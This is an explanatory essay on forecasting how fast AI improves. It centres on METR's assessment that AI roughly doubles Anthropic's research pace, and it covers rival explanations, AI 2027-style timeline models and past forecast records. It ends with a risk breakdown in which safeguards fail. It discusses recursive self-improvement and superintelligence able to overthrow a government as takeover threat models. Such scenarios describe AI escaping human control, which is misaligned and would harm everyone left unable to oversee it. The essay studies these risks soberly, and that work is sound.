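A trial of programmers can measure how much faster people finish a task with AI. A forecaster also needs to know whether this makes the next AI model arrive sooner. AI research acceleration is the factor by which using AI speeds up the development of better AI. At a factor of 2, a company makes a year's worth of progress in six months.

AI's effect on the speed of AI research matters more to a forecast than any single score because it affects how fast all the scores rise. At METR's 131-day doubling time, the best models would go from 16-hour tasks to month-long ones in about 15 months. If AI made development twice as fast as it was when METR measured that trend, this would take seven or eight months. A trend from the years when people did nearly all the research would therefore understate later progress. Forecasters can also count the same speed-up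 twice. METR's doubling time since 2024 is only 89 days, which may already reflect some help from AI, so halving it to account for that help could overstate future progress.

Forecasts also depend on whether the factor stays constant. If it settles at 2, the trend line becomes steeper but stays straight. If better AI raises the factor, and the higher factor brings still better AI sooner, the line bends upwards, and extending even the most recent part of it gives dates that are too late.

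### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, which it used mostly to analyse data.

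Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with figures on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. It withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR also interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

METR thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research usually brings diminishing returns and AI progress depends heavily on growth in computing power. By the end of the project, most of the METR staff working on it believed Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

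The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had previously published an estimate of 1.7. According to Infobae, METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

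Those unreleased models also help distinguish a lasting change in the trend from a single jump. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which finished training between July and October. After a single jump, later models would have improved at the old pace from a higher starting point. According to Brinsa, the new models made a lasting change look more plausible.

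The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not METR's choice of models or its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Other choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. The assumed date of the change can matter even more. In Anthropic's analysis from April 2026, progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 if the change came with Claude Opus 4.5, but by 4.28 if it came one model later, with Opus 4.6. That analysis had very few models after either date, so METR's estimate is much better supported, though it still depends on about a year of data.

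Developers usually get better models partly by using more computing power to train them. Anthropic's training compute was already growing before October 2025, so that growth is part of the earlier trend. Compute could explain faster progress only if it had grown faster than before. METR saw the internal figures and is confident that faster compute growth was not the cause.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. Anthropic staff disagree on the share, according to Brinsa. One interviewee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said researchers used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but with AI they now try far more ideas.

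### What outsiders can check

METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose any redactions and say whether a finding depended on the missing material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's full report ran to about 100 pages. The public version omits the analysis of bottlenecks, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. It also omits METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

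Outsiders can therefore dispute the 1.9 but cannot recalculate the 80%. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. It also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its team had not settled on one. This disagreement makes the 80% harder to trust than most expert opinions, since outsiders can't tell whether the dissenters had the better argument. Forecasters should treat the 80% as useful evidence, but as the opinion of a few well-informed people rather than a measurement.

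Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. That may be a good reason to withhold the evidence, but it does not strengthen the evidence that remains.

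In the public version of its earlier risk report, from August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Someone who read only that version could reasonably have guessed 1.3, because the redaction hid a higher estimate. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be above 2 but considered its estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

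The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, if AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

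### Other explanations for the doubling

Acceleration is the ratio of the later rate of progress to the earlier one, so slow early progress raises it just as fast later progress does. Suppose an index rose by 15 points a year before October 2025 and by 28.5 afterwards, which is an acceleration of 1.9. If a company in Anthropic's position would normally have gained 20 points a year in the earlier period, the acceleration is only about 1.4. METR warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic might also have sped up because it was catching up with competitors, since adopting methods that others have found is quicker than discovering new ones. Progress of that kind would slow once the company drew level.

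METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make 1.9 an overestimate, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make those companies' scores a poor standard for judging Anthropic. The public evidence does not settle which explanation is right, so a cautious forecaster should give 1.4 considerable weight.

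Another weakness is that the index consists of tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Training on such tasks is unusually effective, so scores on them could start to rise faster without a similar speedup in a model's ability to do less tidy work. Chan and Huamani's Associated Press article, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reports that METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks and lists this weakness as one reason it could be overstating the acceleration. METR also has evidence that growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

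In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, Robin Hanson lists other interpretations, including a one-time jump, companies optimising for the metrics, a shift of computing power towards reinforcement learning, and diminishing returns to cash or hardware. He adds that economists would expect total pay for programmers to rise noticeably if AI made them much more productive, and that pay hasn't done so. That is some evidence against large gains across the software industry, but little evidence about gains at one company whose staff have better models than anyone else and use them far more.

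The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano point to spending and other inputs as a rival explanation, and METR's finding about compute answers this only in part. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute that trains models. Anthropic also needs compute for research, to run the smaller experiments that show which ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI let researchers test more ideas, the company would have bought or reassigned more compute to test them. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research:

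software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI multiplies the researchers' effective labour by K and Anthropic also multiplies its research compute by K, progress speeds up by K^0.55 × K^0.45, which is K. AI's direct share of that is 55%, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. The table shows how much AI alone would speed up progress at each share. For example, if progress is 1.9 times as fast, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would make progress 1.72 times as fast.

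| Overall acceleration | AI alone, at an 80% share | AI alone, at a 44% share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4, with all developers' models | 1.32 | 1.18 |
| 1.9, METR's main estimate | 1.72 | 1.40 |
| 2.8, the top of METR's interval | 2.44 | 1.79 |

Tadepalli's argument depends on Anthropic being able to get more compute without paying much more for each unit. If chips were scarce, the company would have expanded its research compute less, and AI would deserve more of the credit. In both his account and METR's, AI speeds the company up, but they differ on what would happen if research compute stopped growing. In that case the lower share of credit for AI is the better guide, which is why Tadepalli thinks his argument favours regulations that restrict research compute.

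### Inferring research speed from code

Before METR had this access, outsiders had to work from what Anthropic published. For example, The Anthropic Institute's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were each producing about eight times as much code as a few years earlier, and that Claude had written more than 80% of the code they merged. Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research, so around the end of June 2026 Kwa tried to estimate how much more research the extra code represented.

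He began with a standard economic formula in which research output depends on code and on everything else a researcher does, such as thinking and discussing results. If researchers spent a share β of their time on coding before AI, code output has risen by a factor M, and AI does not help with the rest, then:

researcher uplift = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, researchers get 2.83 times as much done. The formula assumes that code can be moderately substituted for other work, but Kwa found that the uplift stays between 2.75 and 2.91 whether substitution is hard or easy. If it is hard, researchers must be coding about 23 times as fast and spending only 17% of their time coding. If it is easy, they are coding about five times as fast and spending 83% of their time coding.

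The result is much more sensitive to β, which Kwa set at 0.5 because that was roughly the median value considered reasonable by the people he asked. A β of 0.3 gives an uplift of 1.9, and a β of 0.7 gives 4.3. The result also depends on a line of code being worth as much as it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, developers seemed to write about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the estimate was very rough. Dividing by 1.8 leaves 4.4 times as much code, and Kwa's more cautious model, in which AI helps less with high-stakes code, then gives an uplift of only 1.8 to 2.1.

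Kwa replies that output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times and then 8 times in the following two quarters. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, so wordier code can't explain much of the later increase. This is a fair response to the concern about length, but it doesn't address whether the extra code is useful. Kwa says people at METR now generate a lot of code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool for drawing diagrams of a project's tasks. A commenter on Kwa's post similarly wrote from experience that a team could now test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

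Kwa's central estimate was an uplift of about 2.5. He notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and that apart from him, only Claude checked the mathematics. The estimate is best read as showing that coding agents could plausibly have doubled researchers' output by mid-2026, not that they did.

Even a correct figure for researchers' uplift would overstate the effect on AI progress, because research also needs compute. With Greenblatt's exponents, an uplift of 2.83 speeds up research by a factor of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77, and doubling the speed takes an uplift of about 3.5. This helps explain how Anthropic's overall acceleration could be well short of a doubling, as the company said in April, while its staff produced so much more code.

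### How fast researchers would have to be

Ajeya Cotra worked backward from the doubling, asking how much AI must be helping researchers to cause it. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

Models improve partly because developers use more training compute and partly because they find better algorithms. Suppose each contributes half of normal progress. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, doubling total progress requires algorithms to improve three times as fast, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. If algorithms contribute two thirds of progress, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.

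Finding better algorithms requires both labour and experiments. If the two are equally important and compute for experiments doesn't grow any faster, labour has to rise by the square of the acceleration, so going 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Researchers also use up the easier ideas sooner when they work faster, so this uplift in labour has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra arrives at an uplift of about 10, equivalent to each researcher doing ten days' work in a day.

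The same calculation with Kwa's figure gives a much smaller effect. If research on algorithms goes 1.77 times as fast and algorithms contribute between half and two thirds of progress, total progress goes 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. That is close to METR's estimate with all developers' models, and well below 1.9. Kwa's figure and the 1.9 estimate could still be consistent, because Kwa's data end in the spring and Anthropic's newest internal models are more capable. Otherwise, either AI helps a great deal with work other than coding, or part of the acceleration has another cause.

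Cotra inferred the tenfold figure from METR's conclusion, so the figure can't also count as evidence for that conclusion. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic also increased its research compute, the same doubling requires a much smaller contribution from the researchers.

### Asking the staff

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff reported a similar number. In informal October polls on Slack, where staff voted by adding emoji to a message, their average answer for the best internal model was a twelvefold gain. METR considered this very weak evidence. Its closeness to Cotra's figure of ten should not add much confidence either, because people who find AI exciting might well give a large number whether or not research had sped up.

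In May, METR had already criticised Anthropic's use of staff opinions. Anthropic had cited an internal survey in its February 2026 risk report to support its argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR objected that the survey was small, that its wording and answer options were poor, and that earlier research had shown how badly people judge their own gains. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters in a small sample. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

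Anthropic's argument was about whether AI could fully automate research. The second part of METR's criticism, which bears more directly on forecasts, was that AI could speed up research substantially long before that. A survey about only whether a model can replace a researcher would not measure that speedup.

Staff surveys can overstate or understate AI's effect, depending on the question. In March 2026 the median respondent to another Anthropic survey reported a fourfold gain in output. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt argued that if the gain were truly fourfold, Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and giving it up to have every technical employee work four times as fast, in meetings as well as at the keyboard. He thought this very unlikely. Another outside estimate from early 2026, in *My picture of the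 present in AI*, put the speed-up in research engineering at Anthropic and OpenAI at about 1.6 times.

The reported gains rose from 4 to 12, and the 12 in October was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. These figures don't establish a trend, because they mix an average of emoji votes with the median of a survey, and the two aren't comparable.

### Whether the acceleration would feed itself

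A doubled pace would shorten most forecasts, and many people did move their dates forward after METR's report. A much larger change would follow if acceleration led to more acceleration. Whether it does depends largely on how quickly good ideas run out, which economists summarise in a parameter called r. Each doubling of cumulative research effort, meaning all the work done on a problem so far, yields r doublings of software efficiency, or how much a given amount of computing can achieve:

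software efficiency ∝ (cumulative research effort)^r

Now suppose that AI does all the research and the amount of compute is fixed. When efficiency doubles, the same computers can do twice as much research per day. But the next doubling of efficiency also takes more research than the last, by a factor of 2^(1/r). Dividing the extra work by the extra speed shows how long each doubling takes compared with the one before:

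2^(1/r) / 2

If r is 1, this equals 1 and efficiency doubles at a steady rate. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last and progress slows, even though AI is doing all the work. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Time for the fifth doubling | Total time for ten doublings |
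|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 20 months | 27 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 3.8 months | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 1.5 months | 1.7 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. Modest differences in r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, determine whether that takes a century or a few years. Nobody has measured r precisely for the most advanced AI research.

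William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), cite estimates of r from four fields of software, most of them above 1. One objection is that these fields are too narrow to represent AI development, which combines many kinds of research and engineering. But the narrowness could also make the estimates too low. Researchers who work on a single well-defined problem may run out of good ideas quickly, whereas those developing general AI can switch to another approach when one stops producing results. It is reasonable to guess from this that the estimates are too low, but the argument doesn't establish a particular value of r.

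A more serious difficulty is that experiments need compute. In the calculation above, research speeds up in proportion to the number of AI researchers, even though they all share the same fixed compute. If Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour holds, doubling the number of researchers makes research only 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast, and progress accelerates only if r is above 1 / 0.55, or about 1.8. Better algorithms might also reduce the compute that experiments need, which would lower that threshold.

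METR saw no evidence that algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments would hold Anthropic back significantly in the next 12 months. It is not confident of this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic's research is also still far from fully automated. Staff told METR that AI mainly assists people, with early signs that it will soon contribute more on its own. Kwa estimates that compute is growing about threefold a year, so progress could keep accelerating for some time even if r is below 1.

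## How findings become dated forecasts, and how those have fared

To turn findings like these into a date, a forecaster has to combine measured trends with guesses about things nobody has measured. The best-known public attempt is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. Its main text is a month-by-month story in which AI takes over coding, then AI research, and becomes far more capable than people by the end of 2027. Its appendices give numerical forecasts.

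The story was not the authors' central forecast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled that the team gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the story's AIs develop, because any prediction that specific is unlikely. Events in the story also happen earlier than the authors' median dates, although 2027 was close to the year most of them thought most likely. A median can fall later than the most likely year because AI could arrive decades later than expected but only a few years earlier.

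### From a horizon to a year

One method behind *AI 2027* began with METR's 80% time horizon, which was then about 15 minutes. The forecasters chose a target horizon at which an AI could do all of an AI company's coding, estimated how fast horizons would grow, and calculated when the trend would reach the target. METR had measured the starting point and past growth, but the target was a judgement. Lifland chose ten years, to allow for the gap between METR's tidy tasks and real work, while a co-author chose a month and a half. Those targets are more than six doublings apart, which is about two years of growth if horizons double every four months.

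In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a more elaborate successor, the AI Futures Model, and explained it in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The model first estimates when an "automated coder" could replace a company's whole coding staff. It extends METR's trend but allows growth to slow if chips, money or staff run short, and to speed up as AI helps with research. It then estimates when AI will match the best human researchers at "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. At that point the company would have a "superhuman AI researcher" that makes its human researchers obsolete. Finally, it models how fast AI would improve itself after that. The AI Futures Project says that data supports only some of the model's inputs and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

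The AI Futures Project reported that in April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the doubling time from 5.5 months to about four, and the 80% horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The table shows a much simpler calculation with the same inputs. It starts from Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of 70 minutes in February 2026, counts a working year as 2,000 hours, and ignores AI's help with research and any slowdown in investment.

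| Each doubling takes | Three-year target, first doubling 5.5 months | One-year target, first doubling 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | May 2036 | January 2032 |
| the same time | October 2031 | September 2029 |
| 10% less than the last | June 2029 | May 2028 |
| 20% less than the last | April 2028 | August 2027 |

If growth is steady, Kokotajlo's two changes make the date 25 months earlier. With the older inputs, the date becomes 28 months earlier if each doubling is assumed to take 10% less time than the one before. The assumption about acceleration therefore matters about as much as both of his changes together, and it has the least evidence behind it.

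Changing a forecasting model's formula can also shift its forecast more than new evidence does. The *AI 2027* model had put automated coding in 2027 or 2028, and its successor put it in 2032. The forecasters attribute most of this change to better modeling of how AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated, and say that it changed their views more than anything they had observed about AI in the meantime.

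Forecasters also use judgement to adjust a model's output. With Lifland's inputs, the new model gave late 2030 for automated coding, but he moved his median to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. He gave a 10% chance of automated coding by mid-2027 and a 90% chance by 2085. Kokotajlo's intuition was that automated coding was less than five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model.

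By August 2026 the forecasters had conceded in their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what time horizon would amount to automated coding, or whether any finite one would. They added a method that extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of one means no help, so they extrapolate uplift minus one, and a rise from 1.5 to 2 counts as a doubling. A target level of uplift is easier to interpret than a target time horizon, but the current level is harder to measure, as the trials of programmers showed.

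### Several curves for the same data

In 2025 a computational physicist published a long critique of the *AI 2027* code. The critic compared two upward-bending curves, each with three adjustable numbers, that both fitted METR's data closely. One reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other reached a horizon of only a few months. The critic also sketched six scenarios of future progress that all fitted the data, and argued that the forecast came from choosing among such scenarios. Moss found the same problem with METR's newer data.

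Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model, but he disagreed with the critic about method. The December 2025 account argues that a model makes forecasters' guesses explicit, so that others can change them. It adds that extrapolating trends seems to have a better record than intuition alone. Users who reject the authors' argument for acceleration can choose steady or slowing growth in the model.

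This is a good reason to publish a model, but the date is no better supported than the guesses behind it. Someone who doubts that growth will accelerate can enter assumptions that reflect that doubt and get a date decades away, so the model gives them little reason to change their mind.

### The changes of November 2026

Five days after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of one before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

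They used several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend people's own reports of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's graph of how far it has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per point on a capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
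| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Several of the methods rely on the same METR assessment, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The last method keeps only the simulated futures in which AI makes progress at least about 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given that less than a 4% chance. A model that gave such a low probability to what happened may be wrong, and its few matching runs may be a poor guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but reached no strong conclusions. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the forecast date moved later.

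METR's estimate could also be wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance that the true speed-up is at least 1.7, and thinks METR would report such a figure with probability 0.6 if that is true and 0.1 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 6, so METR's report raises the forecaster's 4% to only 20%. A forecaster who treats 1.7 as a known fact ignores the remaining uncertainty. Lifland and colleagues say their argument depends on METR being right, but redactions in METR's report make its estimate hard for outsiders to check.

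Tom Davidson, who has built his own forecasting models, changed his mind in a more limited way. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) became much more confident that AI would soon fully automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. He argued that a doubled pace rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would cancel most of the gains from extra research labour, but that a shortage could still matter later. Six days later, he revised the piece to make the first update conditional on taking METR's report at face value.

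Some people thought the report should have changed forecasts little because they already expected its result. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, made only minor updates and was surprised that others were surprised. Six weeks earlier, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. The report's figure of 1.7 was a small step for someone who believed that estimate, but a large one for Greenblatt, who had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

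Other people barely changed their forecasts because they found the evidence thin. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought METR's report was "missing too much". It also reports that OpenAI, using a metric similar to METR's, found only a small increase in its own models' rate of progress. OpenAI's finding is a serious objection to any industry-wide forecast. If AI assistance by itself doubles the pace of research, OpenAI's pace should have risen noticeably too, unless its staff get much less help from AI or something else slowed the company down.

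Christiano's timeline also became much shorter. In 2022 he gave transformative AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2040. In an interview with Patel (2026), published as *Paul Christiano*, he gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. He was speaking as a private citizen, though he had recently joined OpenAI's board.

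In the lectures collected in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that AI will soon start to automate AI research as it has already automated mathematics. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he thinks AI's mathematical advances in October surpassed those of the previous decade. He accepts that machine learning is messier than mathematics and needs more computing power for experiments, but says it attracts far more investment.

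The comparison works best for research that a program can score quickly, such as making an algorithm more efficient, and is weaker for deciding what to study. In the same month as the lectures, METR's graders reviewed AI evaluations that models had designed and found none of them useful. For Christiano's forecast to hold, either models must soon improve at this kind of judgement or AI companies must be able to make very fast progress without it.

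### How the forecasts for 2025 turned out

Around the start of 2025, the 421 people in the AI Digest survey made forecasts for the end of that year. Roughly a third of them also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The table gives the results from Epoch AI. A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches human experts, and OSWorld tests simple computer use.

| Question | When people forecast | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
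|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| RE-Bench | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming computers and technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73.0% |

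The FrontierMath forecast looks almost perfect partly because two errors cancelled out. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median made afterwards was about 10% above it.

SWE-bench Verified is the only benchmark on which people forecast too high a score. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions had limited the scores, because other analyses suggested that only 5% to 10% were faulty. But if OpenAI's later audit is right that flawed tasks limit honest scores to about 83.6%, no model could honestly have reached the median forecast of 88%. The shortfall is therefore weak evidence that models improved more slowly than people expected.

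Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple each year. The survey also gave them an outdated figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. But even tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold. Respondents did worse at forecasting AI's effects on the world than benchmark results, possibly because they had less past data on those effects.

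On the benchmark questions, people who expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 averaged −0.014, and those who expected it later averaged +0.059. The difference is small (p = 0.39), given that individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. These questions tested forecasts of benchmark scores, not beliefs about what the scores imply for jobs, so the result doesn't show that the two views are equally good. The survey also included few people with very long timelines, since 90% of respondents expected such machines by 2040.

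The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports this, with revenue as a possible exception. Customers were paying almost twice as much as forecasters expected, which is some evidence that models are useful, but the revenue could come from a few uses, such as coding, and be little evidence of usefulness in most jobs.

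### Other records

The 2022 tournament covered a longer period, and its forecasters did worse on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the AI questions and found that both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks, the superforecasters by more. Their low probabilities for an olympiad gold by 2025 fit that pattern. The forecasts predate ChatGPT, so they show how hard it was to foresee the next three years, but not how well people forecast now, with far more data.

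*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that essentially everything *AI 2027* had predicted for August had happened by the end of September 2025. These were the easiest predictions to check. When the scenario's authors graded it themselves, they found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, but that AI's boost to research was only 17% of what they had predicted. Yet in November 2026 they interpreted METR's report to mean that this boost was five months ahead of the scenario. The boost may have risen very quickly, but the two assessments also used different evidence, so part of the jump could come from the change in method.

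Greenblatt's forecasts erred in both directions within about a year. He had thought there were fairly strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, reported that horizons were doubling every 135 days that year, compared with 185 in 2024, and concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before. He later underestimated models on software tasks that are easy to check, writing in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that horizons there seemed to be about 20 times those on METR's suite, when he had expected four times.

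At least one forecast for 2026 was easily right. *17 predictions for AI in 2026* (Lee, 2025) gave a 75% chance that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle would spend more than $500 billion on capital projects. By October, according to Fortune, the first four alone planned to spend as much as $740 billion. But one correct forecast is weak evidence of skill, because someone guessing at even odds would also often be right. A forecaster's 75% predictions earn credit only if about three in four come true over many questions.

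### From one good year to a longer forecast

The 2025 survey shows that informed people can forecast benchmark scores a year ahead reasonably well, at least when they have recent scores to extrapolate from. It is less evidence than five separate benchmark results would suggest, because a strong new model tends to raise all the scores at once. If the forecast errors on five benchmarks have a correlation of 0.7 with one another, their average is only as informative as this many independent results:

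5 / (1 + 4 × 0.7) ≈ 1.3

Small errors in a growth rate also accumulate. Suppose AI needs a trillion times more effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) to do some job. Reaching that level takes about 25 years if effective computing power triples every year, and 12 years if it grows tenfold every year.

In the most influential forecast of the early 2020s, published in 2020, Cotra used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need, and put its arrival in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that most of the disputed assumptions held up but that the date was about 20 years too late. Davidson later used the same approach to build a model that gave a date of about 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and the AI Futures forecasters report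 that newer data moves his model's date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

A long-range forecast is easier to test if it includes predictions about the years before its final date. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt gave Anthropic some credit for making predictions at all, but wished the predictions had been more precise and had included intermediate ones. He tried to define Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027, now months away, clearly enough to be checked, and thought it unlikely to come true.

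Predictions are most informative when forecasters disagree about them. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion published on 27 November, that Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AIs more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. An explosion by then would favour Kokotajlo's forecast by a likelihood ratio of at least 2.5, and its absence would favour Erdil's by at least 1.6. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil, whose median for full automation is 2040, expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

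## What capability findings say about catastrophic risk

Even a correct forecast of when superintelligence will arrive would not show how dangerous it will be. For an AI ability to cause a catastrophe, the ability has to exist, a person or an AI system has to use it harmfully, safeguards have to fail, and the attempt has to do harm on a very large scale. Benchmark scores, time horizons and proofs are evidence about whether the ability exists. Evidence of faster AI research also bears on that condition, since faster research mainly makes the ability arrive sooner.

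The risk from one ability is the product of the four probabilities, each estimated assuming the earlier steps have happened. Some risk also exists without AI. The table uses invented numbers for a single year and a background risk of 0.3%.

| | Ability exists | Harmful use | Safeguards fail | Catastrophe follows | Risk through AI | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong protections, before a finding | 20% | 5% | 20% | 10% | 0.02% | 0.32% |
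| Strong protections, after it | 80% | 5% | 20% | 10% | 0.08% | 0.38% |
| Weak protections, before a finding | 20% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Weak protections, after it | 80% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 2.4% | 2.7% |

For the same capability finding, total risk rises by about a fifth with strong protections and triples with weak ones. People who agree about what AI can do can therefore still disagree about how much it increases the risk.

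The later steps can also change in response to the finding. If companies with strong protections reacted by cutting the failure rate of their safeguards from 20% to 4%, the risk through AI would be 0.016%, slightly lower than before. If the news led more people to try, the risk would rise by more than the table shows.

### From a test score to the risk of an epidemic

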